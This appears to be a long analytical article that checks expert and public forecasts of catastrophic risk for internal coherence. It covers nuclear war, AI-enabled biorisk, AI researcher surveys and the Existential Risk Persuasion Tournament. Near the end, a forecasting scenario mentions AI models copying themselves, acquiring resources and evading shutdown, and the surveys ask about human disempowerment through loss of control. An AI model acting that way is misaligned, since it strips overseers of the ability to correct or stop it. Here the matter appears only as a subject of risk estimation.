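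The answer scale could have produced some of this pattern, because forecasters had to round to a multiple of 10%. Someone who believes the five-year risk is 6% writes 10%. At a steady rate, that belief implies 12% over 10 years and 27% over 25, which round to 10% and 30%. But applying the formula to the written five-year answer of 10% gives 19% and 41%, so a perfectly coherent forecaster looks like someone who forgot to adjust for the longer periods. Because these events were rare, more of the 10% answers probably stood for beliefs a little below 10% than above it.

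The study also provides weak evidence that coherence and accuracy go together. Experts on nuclear proliferation predicted it more accurately than the other forecasters did (average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057, respectively), and their answers were closest to the steady-rate formula. But in a regression covering both topics, expertise made no significant difference to how well answers fitted the formula, and experts on borders were no more accurate than anyone else.

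### Epidemics and language models

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The panel then estimated it again, assuming that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, had reached various levels of skill by early 2026. There were 13 such scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

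| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* objects that the researchers invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 finished a survey that could take 5 to 15 hours. Those 46 may well be unusually worried about the subject or interested in it. That is a good reason not to treat 0.3% as the whole field's view, but it doesn't affect whether a participant's answers are logically consistent.

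By the law of total probability, an expert's 0.3% has to be a weighted average of the risk if AI passes the virology test by early 2026 and the risk if it doesn't. If the expert gives 1.5% for the first case, the chance of a pass determines the risk in the other:

| Chance that AI passes | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | −0.21% (impossible) |

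An expert who gave these two answers can't coherently have thought a pass more than 20% likely. The median figures look compatible, since most participants didn't expect a pass until after 2030, but they can't show whether each expert was coherent. Someone who expected a pass in 2031 could still have thought one by early 2026 was 25% likely, which would be incoherent with these two answers. A proper test needs each expert's own probability of a pass by early 2026, and preferably their estimate of the risk without one. The nuclear survey did collect that second estimate for its events.

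The same rule applies to the safeguards. Suppose an expert accepts the table's 1.25% and 0.4% and thinks that, if AI became this helpful to non-experts, companies and governments would have a 60% chance of adopting the safeguards. The risk without safeguards must then be about 2.5%. A policymaker who took 1.25% as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate that risk by half, unless the expert had understood the question to rule out new safeguards.

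The study asked only about 2028, so its forecasts can't be checked for consistency across time horizons. Most of the panel expected AI to gain these skills in the 2030s, so they can hardly have thought the risk would stay at 0.3% a year, the rate that would give a 20% risk by 2100.

### What happened when the news came in

OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The usual rule for updating a forecast is to adopt the conditional probability once the condition is met. An expert who had said 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model matched the virologists should therefore have moved to about 1.5%, unless other news gave reason for a lower estimate.

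Parry, Williams and colleagues found no such jump when they later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which can only make the event more likely. The panels were different, so this is at most inconsistency at the group level. Respondents may also have learned of new safeguards, or decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed when it was hypothetical.

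These forecasters also predicted the results of a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with the internet alone and some with language models too. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after seeing these results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell to 0.2%.

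Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be given different results from a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the language-model group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. The overall risk should be an average of these figures, weighted by how likely each result is. After the trial, the median forecast was that 7% of the group would succeed in the repeat, so the overall risk should have been 0.3% or slightly more. The stated 0.2% is a little low, but a gap that small could easily arise because the medians can come from different people.

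The forecasts from before the trial fit less well. Forecasters then expected 27% of the language-model group to succeed. If they already judged the scenarios this way, their overall risk estimate should have been nearer 0.7% than 0.3%. This comparison is inexact, because the scenarios assumed that 5% would succeed without language models, while the forecasters had expected 12%. The mismatch may again exist only between medians.

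The trial provides better evidence about accuracy. Superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 8% for the internet group and 16% for the language-model group, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and they aren't evidence of which group's probabilities were most coherent.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a coherence check into the survey. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a model of the yearly risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. They gave ranges for each factor, such as how many people have the necessary skills and how many of those would try. A program then showed them the risk their answers implied, and they gave a final estimate, which could differ from it. Righetti later let them revise their answers and alerted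 anyone whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies.

Several reviewers gave final estimates that differed from the calculated risk. This was coherent if they thought the model had left something out, but not if they accepted both the model and their own figures for every factor. The reviewers' median final estimate was 0.1% a year, close to Righetti's 0.15%. This agreement is weaker support because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before giving theirs, and a reviewer who copied those estimates would have passed the coherence check.

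## Surveys of AI researchers: equivalent questions, different answers

Righetti's reviewers all answered the same questions, so a program could compare each person's answers immediately. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, each respondent instead answered one of several versions of a question, assigned at random to test how much the wording mattered.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey in the series, which 352 machine learning researchers answered in 2016. Baobao Zhang, one of the paper's authors, led a similar survey in 2019 with 524 participants. The research group AI Impacts then repeated most of the original questions with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and published both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts wrote in its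 *FAQ* that the results were coming soon.

Because respondents were randomly assigned, as the doctors in Tel Aviv were, clearly different answers to two equivalent versions of a question must be due to the wording. Such a difference shows only that the group is inconsistent, because a respondent who saw both versions might have noticed the connection and given matching answers.

Medians of coherent answers don't always add up, but they stay in order. If everyone thinks A is no more likely than B, neither the median nor the mean for A can be higher than the one for B. So if the answers of two randomly assigned groups put nested events in the wrong order by more than chance would explain, averaging did not cause the error.

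### Every task or every occupation

One version of the survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labor. Both told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

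An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Respondents should therefore expect full automation of labor no later than the arrival of such machines, but they put it decades later in all three survey rounds that asked about both.

| Survey | 50% chance of every task by | 50% chance of every occupation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259 responses) | 2138 (97 responses) | 77 years |
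| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

AI progress has since overtaken many of the forecasts behind these dates, so the dates in the table are now mainly of interest for the gap between them. In 2016, researchers expected AI to need about 43 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, but AI systems were doing so within about ten. A more recent panel also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached that score on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

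Several differences between the two versions might explain the gap without any inconsistency. The blogger thezvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job. That forecast would be sensible, but to base their answers on it, respondents would have had to ignore the instruction to think about feasibility.

Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A war or an economic collapse could delay automation, so answers without this assumption should give later dates. But this could explain the whole gap only if respondents were unusually pessimistic about disruption. In 2023 they gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which implies roughly 15% by 2047 if the chance rises evenly in between. Assuming no disruption, they gave machines that do every task a 50%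 chance by 2047. Even if disruption always prevented full automation, respondents would have to give it a probability of about 70% to reduce the chance from 50% to 15%.

The order of the questions probably mattered more. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for it. In 2023 the most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work, their own field. Considering specific occupations first is a form of unpacking, and makes it easier to think of reasons why *some* job will resist automation. Respondents asked about "every task" had no such list of difficult cases to consider.

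The inconsistency can't come only from thinking about the last job to be automated, because it also appears for a single occupation that respondents judged earlier. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, but put the automation of AI research at 109 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Yet a machine that could do every task could also do AI research. Respondents seem to judge a named profession by its hardest parts, whereas "every task" may make them think of a general trend in computing.

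The dates also depend on how the survey team combined the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For full automation of labor, that year often lay far beyond the years the form had asked about, since one version stopped at 50 years. However, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that more flexible curves made minimal difference. In 2016 the gap between tasks and occupations also appeared in the medians of people's answers, which were 41 years for every task and 100 for every occupation. Rounding may have contributed a little, because someone whose estimate is 80 years is likely to write 100, but it can't produce a difference of about 60 years.

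Most of the gap is therefore probably a framing effect, though the survey team says it doesn't know the cause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also treats the gap as a framing effect, but it wrongly defines the tasks question as asking about machines that can do *most* human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues attribute that definition to an older survey and call it less demanding than theirs. A gap of several decades would be coherent under that definition, since doing most jobs adequately is much easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply than people.

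In its re-analysis, AI Impacts proposes combining the answers to both questions into one forecast. This at least prevents people from quoting whichever date suits them. But the combined date would depend on the weight given to each version, and the data don't show what the weights should be. We would learn much more by asking a few hundred respondents both questions and then asking them to explain any gap between their answers.

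### A chance for each date or a date for each chance

The surveys also asked about each milestone in two formats. In the fixed-year format, respondents estimated the probability that the milestone would be reached by each of several dates. In the fixed-probability format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Grace and colleagues call the two formats logically equivalent, apart from sampling different points. Both sample the same curve, which gives a person's probability that the milestone will have happened by each year. Respondents give a probability for a stated year in the fixed-year format, and a year for a stated probability in the fixed-probability format. To be consistent, someone who says that the chance reaches 50% after 17 years must give at least 50% when asked about 20 years.

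In 2023, the 875 people who answered the fixed-probability version of the tasks question gave a 50% chance within 17 years. The answers of the 837 people given the fixed-year version didn't reach 50% until 34 years. The fixed-probability format also produced earlier dates in 2016, by about 29% after adjusting for region, seniority, citations and gender.

This is a cleaner test than the one on tasks and occupations because the definition of the milestone is identical. Rounding can't account for much of the difference. If the risk is steady and reaches 50% after 34 years, it is about 29% after 17 years, 21 points below the other group's answer. Rounding to the nearest 10% moves an answer by five points at most. Curve fitting is also an unlikely cause, because the fixed-year form asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, and 34 lies between 20 and 40.

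The pull towards an equal split can't explain this gap either. With two possibilities (the milestone has happened or it hasn't), it raises probabilities below 50% and lowers those above, but leaves 50% unchanged, so the date at which the probability reaches 50% doesn't move. The noise model also leaves that date unchanged.

Some respondents may have misread the fixed-year question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the machines arrive in the first 10 years, 30% in the next 10 and 50% in the 20 years after that. They should answer 20%, 50% and 100%, but if they treat the periods as separate, they will answer 20%, 30% and 50%. The analyst will then conclude that they expect a 50% chance within 40 years, when they meant within 20 years. The survey team removed answers that added up to 100% only if the same person's probabilities had fallen over time on another question, so a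 respondent who made the mistake without ever giving falling probabilities would have stayed in the data.

Out of 17,793 answers, the team removed 117 of this kind and another 555 in which the probabilities fell over time. These 555, about 3% of the total, are the survey's clearest evidence that individuals contradicted themselves, though some of those people may only have misunderstood the form. Undetected misreadings would have to be far more common than the detected ones to double the average date.

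A likelier cause, in my judgment-free reading of the formats, is what each one takes for granted.

 

Asking how long it will take for an event to reach a 90% chance suggests that it eventually will. Respondents who doubt this can write "never", which Grace and colleagues counted as 100 million years, but the question encourages them to give a number. If asked for the probability by a fixed year, they can simply give low percentages. The team found no clear guidance on which format produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

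### Extinction with and without a cause

The 2022 and 2023 surveys also randomly assigned people to a broad or a narrow question. The broad question was about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and the narrow one was about the same outcome through human inability to control AI. The 2023 survey added a third version, which limited the broad question to the next 100 years.

In 2022, the median answer was 10% for the narrow question and 5% for the broad one. The narrow question also had the higher median in 2023. The 2022 result would be weak evidence by itself, because only 149 people answered the broad version and 162 the narrow one. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can move from 5% to 10% if a few respondents answer differently.

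The 2023 samples were much larger, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% shows how much the medians exaggerate the difference.

| Version (2023) | Respondents | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, through failure to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The median doubled because the share rose from just under half to just over half. A four-point difference between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The means differ more clearly, so the wording probably had an effect, but "researchers think the narrower event is twice as likely" would be a poor summary.

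Adding a deadline also narrows the event, and it lowered the answers, as it should. Only adding a cause raised them. This fits the explanation that a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, as with the conjunction errors about Poland and the Soviet Union. A few respondents may also have read the narrow question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans failed to control AI. That probability could be much higher without being incoherent. Others might blame a loss of control on human carelessness rather than on "AI advances", in which case the broad event would not include every case of the narrow one.

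All participants in the survey also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This allows a comparison within individuals. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, but the mean answer to the broad extinction question was 16.2%, even though extinction is only one of the extremely bad outcomes.

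The people who answered the broad question were a random subset of those who answered the five-outcome question, so their mean for "extremely bad" should have been close to 9%. If it was, some of them must have given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than all extremely bad outcomes together. The five-outcome question assumed that the machines would exist, but by the law of total probability, the overall risk can be higher than the risk with such machines only if AI is more dangerous without them. Respondents could still be consistent if they believed that permanent disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad, for example because the machines might rule kindly.

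The median answer to both questions was 5%, so the difference in means must come largely from people who gave high answers. Some of them may have written 50% to mean they had no idea, which is easier to do on a question about one event than on a form with five boxes. The survey team has published the anonymized answers, so an analyst could count how many people contradicted themselves.

Later surveys are harder to compare because they changed the questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the broad extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard, adding the word "unimpeded" and replacing the blank space with ranges to choose from. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The comparison can't show how much the wording mattered, because people who attend a talk on AI risk differ from AI researchers and more than two years had passed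 between the surveys. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament isolated the effect of the answer format in an experiment with the public, by comparing percentages with odds of "1 in X".

Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers did not centre on existential risk. This is compatible with a median of 5% for extinction, because someone can accept that figure and still worry more about harms that are more likely or more immediate. In the 2023 survey, too, more respondents were seriously concerned about the spread of false information (86%) than about any other scenario. An open question doesn't push people towards listed risks, but they may leave out risks they would take seriously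 if reminded, as the students did with the pruned fault tree.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a policy preference, so the rules of probability can't show whether it is consistent with the risks the researchers expect. Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 5% can coherently disagree about whether to slow down if they disagree about the benefits of AI or about whether a slowdown would work.

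## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the risks from AI alongside those from nuclear war and other dangers, and argued with each other about their answers. This was a much slower method than the surveys of AI researchers, whose respondents answered alone. Random assignment also kept most of those respondents from seeing the questions that would have exposed a contradiction.

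According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the Institute, 89 of the participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar swaps the two numbers in a companion post on AI, but she also counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions, so 89 must be right.) Participants first made their forecasts in private. Over three more stages, they worked in teams on an online platform, wrote up the main arguments and revised their forecasts.

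Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. Rewarding accuracy was harder because a forecast about 2100 can't be checked for decades. For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested this method on questions with known answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group scored by neither method. This is encouraging, but the study did not test whether the method works for events a lifetime away.

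A catastrophe, in the tournament, meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain. These are the medians when forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT:

| Cause | Who answered | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
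| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Other natural hazards | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
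| Any cause | All experts | – | – | 20% | – | – | 6% |

The experts' totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

### Checking the order

The medians pass the simplest tests of coherence. In every row the probabilities rise with time, extinction is always less likely than catastrophe, and no single cause has a higher probability than the total for the same group.

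The natural hazards allow a stricter test, because asteroids and supervolcanoes should be about as dangerous in one decade as in the next. The superforecasters' extinction figures are impressively steady for such small numbers, implying a yearly risk of about 0.00005% until 2030, the same from 2030 to 2050, and 0.00006% for the rest of the century.

The nuclear figures are odder. The implied yearly risk of catastrophe stays between 0.04% and 0.07% throughout, but extinction is 1/500 as likely as catastrophe in the forecasts for 2030 and about 1/54 in those for 2100. Forecasters may have expected later nuclear wars to be far deadlier, but it is at least as likely that they had trouble choosing between 0.001% and 0.01%, or that the medians came from different people.

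The estimates of two groups of superforecasters conflict more clearly. In Williams and colleagues' 2024 nuclear survey, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, which would have to kill about 800 million. Adjusting the tournament estimate to the survey's shorter period still leaves about 1.4%, so the far worse event received the higher probability.

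Different panels gave these answers two years apart, and the tournament began a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when fear of nuclear war was high. The reversal is therefore only an inconsistency between groups. But the thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which seems to have had surprisingly little effect on the answers.

### A total larger than its parts

The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 from the named causes add up to 0.47%, about half their 1% median for total extinction risk. For catastrophe the gap is small, with a sum of 7.98% against a total of 9.05%. In most experiments on unpacking, by contrast, the parts add up to more than the whole.

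The organizers asked for the totals directly rather than calculating them from the causes. They didn't ask for a total for biological risks, so Hadshar adds the figures from two separate questions about pathogens. The organizers put those questions in a short survey after the tournament because the funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas. Most but not all participants answered it, so the sum mixes slightly different groups.

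An individual can coherently give a total above the sum of the named causes if other causes make up the difference. The tournament had no extinction question about climate change, for example, and nobody can list technologies that don't exist yet. Someone who held all the median views would have to give unlisted causes at least 0.53%, which is more than they would give AI. Any overlap between the named causes would raise that figure.

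That is just about believable for 2100, but much less so for earlier dates. By 2050 the total is 0.3%, while AI, nuclear weapons and natural hazards other than disease add up to 0.04%. Even adding all the risk from pathogens up to 2100 brings the sum to only 0.05%. So more than four fifths of the risk before 2050 would have to come from something the tournament didn't name, and it is hard to think what that might be.

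Medians of coherent answers need not add up, which probably explains part of the gap. We can expect this effect to be smaller than usual here, though, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If participants had ranked in exactly the same order on every question, the same person would have been at the median each time, and the medians would have added up just as that person's answers did. The correlation was high but not perfect, so taking medians could still account for some of the gap.

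Rounding may explain more of the gap. A superforecaster whose separate causes add up to 0.6% could easily write 1% for the total. At least a quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more to AI alone, so not many others would have to round up for the median total to reach 1%.

Support theory, the pull towards an equal split and noise in recall all predict that the parts will sum to more than the total. Any such effect must have been weaker here than whatever pushed the total up. The Institute has published the individual forecasts, so an analyst could check whether the gap holds for individuals by subtracting each superforecaster's sum from the same person's total.

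### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. In a parallel question, they asked participants to assume transformative AI, which would count as having arrived if, in some year, the world economy was more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

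The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% under either assumption. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 without any assumption was 0.225%, which is lower than the 0.38% in the table because not everyone took the later survey. Assuming advanced AI therefore seems to have more than quadrupled their median estimate.

By the law of total probability, the overall risk has to be at least the risk with AGI multiplied by the chance of AGI:

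0.225% ≥ 1% × P(AGI by 2070)

So anyone who holds both figures can give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5%. The superforecasters' median in the same survey was 13%, which fits. For transformative AI it was 3.75%, which also fits. We can then work out the risk if the milestone isn't reached:

| Milestone by 2070 | Chance of reaching it | Extinction risk by 2100 if reached | Implied risk if not |
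|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 13% | 1% | 0.11% |
| Transformative AI | 3.75% | 1% | 0.19% |

The last column is plausible for AGI, which could still arrive between 2070 and 2100. The figure for transformative AI is stranger, because it means that five sixths of the risk comes from futures in which AI has not produced a year of explosive economic growth by 2070. Perhaps the superforecasters thought AI could be deadly without first causing such growth.

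Elsewhere in the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. This doesn't contradict the stated extinction risk, because the tournament defined "advanced AI" differently from AGI and the median covers a larger group. Treating the two terms as equivalent would be a mistake, since it would imply an overall extinction risk of at least 0.5%, more than twice the stated figure.

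A more serious problem is that the conditional question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. A superforecaster who read it literally would have included nuclear war and every other cause. The right comparison would then be with total extinction risk, for which the superforecasters' median in the main tournament was also 1%. On this reading, AGI adds nothing to the risk, and the limit of 22.5% no longer follows. The AI experts' answers are ambiguous in the same way. Their median rose from 2% for extinction from AI to 6% for extinction given AGI, but 6% is also the median for extinction from any cause among all the tournament's experts. Many respondents probably did think mainly of AI, since the question had just told them to imagine it, but the claim "more than quadrupled" depends on that assumption.

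### Pessimists about everything

A person can be pessimistic about several risks at once without being incoherent. They might think that governments handle emergencies badly, which would make pandemics, nuclear crises and AI all more dangerous. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, suggested something similar in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), saying that some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient.

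The correlation could also come from differences in how people put numbers on their beliefs. If one person writes 5% for "very unlikely" and another writes 0.01%, the first will look like a pessimist about everything, even if the two agree about the world. The tournament can't separate these explanations, and both are probably partly true.

The groups' forecasts moved only a little closer during four months of discussion. Between the private first stage and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger warned against drawing strong conclusions from even this change, because news during those months could have caused it.

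Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that if participants had weighed evidence in a Bayesian way, they should have influenced each other more. They think participants may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

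The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI risk. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" group puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group puts it at 0.12%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the two groups ended about as far apart as they began.

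The concerned group and the skeptics gave surprisingly similar answers to related questions. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, that one of a set of bad outcomes would occur within the next 1,000 years. The set included extinction and a loss of half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing.

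The skeptics' 0.12% and 30% are compatible, even though a steady risk that reached 30% over 1,000 years would already reach about 2.7% by 2100. The skeptics must believe either that nearly all of the danger comes long after the powerful AI they expect this century, or that most of it consists of disasters that don't meet the stricter definition. Karger interprets their answers mainly as a disagreement about timing.

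The skeptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If that happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The scenario therefore contributes only 0.01 percentage points to the overall risk, which is easily consistent with their overall estimate of 0.1%. Arguing over such evidence in advance changed nobody's mind because the skeptics agreed that it would be alarming but didn't expect to see it.

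### Five percent or one in 15 million

The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'.

They then surveyed the same sample again with a different form, which listed ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for tails on a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI to 1 in 30 million.

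| Event by 2100 | Percentage form | "1 in X" form with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

This is much larger than any other framing effect among the cases so far. The examples are irrelevant to extinction, since knowing how rarely lightning kills gives a person no information about AI. Because the same sample answered both forms, many individuals must have given very different answers to logically the same question. Yet a coherence check on either form alone reveals no error, because the estimated risk from AI is lower than the total risk in both.

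The answer a government uses matters because, with eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

The lower answer isn't necessarily better. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 23,000. The public's second answer was about 650 times lower, even though it covered all causes. The examples may just have given people new numbers to choose from. When the organizers later removed the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest probability left. They seem to have meant that extinction was as unlikely as any example given, whatever its probability.

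The survey also changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Testing percentages with very rare examples, and "1 in X" with everyday examples, would separate the two effects.

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, nobody had tried the new form on the superforecasters or experts. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect in these groups. Many of the experts had thought about these risks for years, and superforecasters work with probabilities constantly. Superforecasters also gave tiny numbers in the percentage form, with a median of 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, for extinction from AI by 2030. But even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 750. We won't know how much of the experts' 6% comes from the form until someone runs the experiment on them.

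Researchers can at least test which ways of asking work best for rare events with known frequencies. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about low and middling probabilities. One example is how often a bee or wasp sting kills someone in the United States. Few people know the figure, but it is on record. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, though Karger wasn't sure they would hold up. In 2025 the Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

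### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students:

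| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters here, but worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost about $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. The typical member of each group did no better than a forecast that nothing would change, or than one that extended the current trend.

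Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so these results leave the AI experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk and the superforecasters' 0.38% about as credible as before. However, the superforecasters' confidence that advanced AI was far away now looks like a mistake.

Participants with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group had only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting for years. A perfect score also wouldn't guarantee coherence, because someone who predicted every superforecaster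 median exactly would reproduce the gap between the 1% total and the sum of its parts.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use the tournament as their main example. They consider it the best exercise of its kind, but argue that even its forecasters had no solid basis for their estimates.

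A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to past frequencies, as car insurers do, or to a reliable theory. Asteroid experts use some of both, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, which leaves only personal judgment. Those judgments varied widely in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the written arguments resembled the speculation anyone might engage in. They argue that a government needs a better justification to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models.

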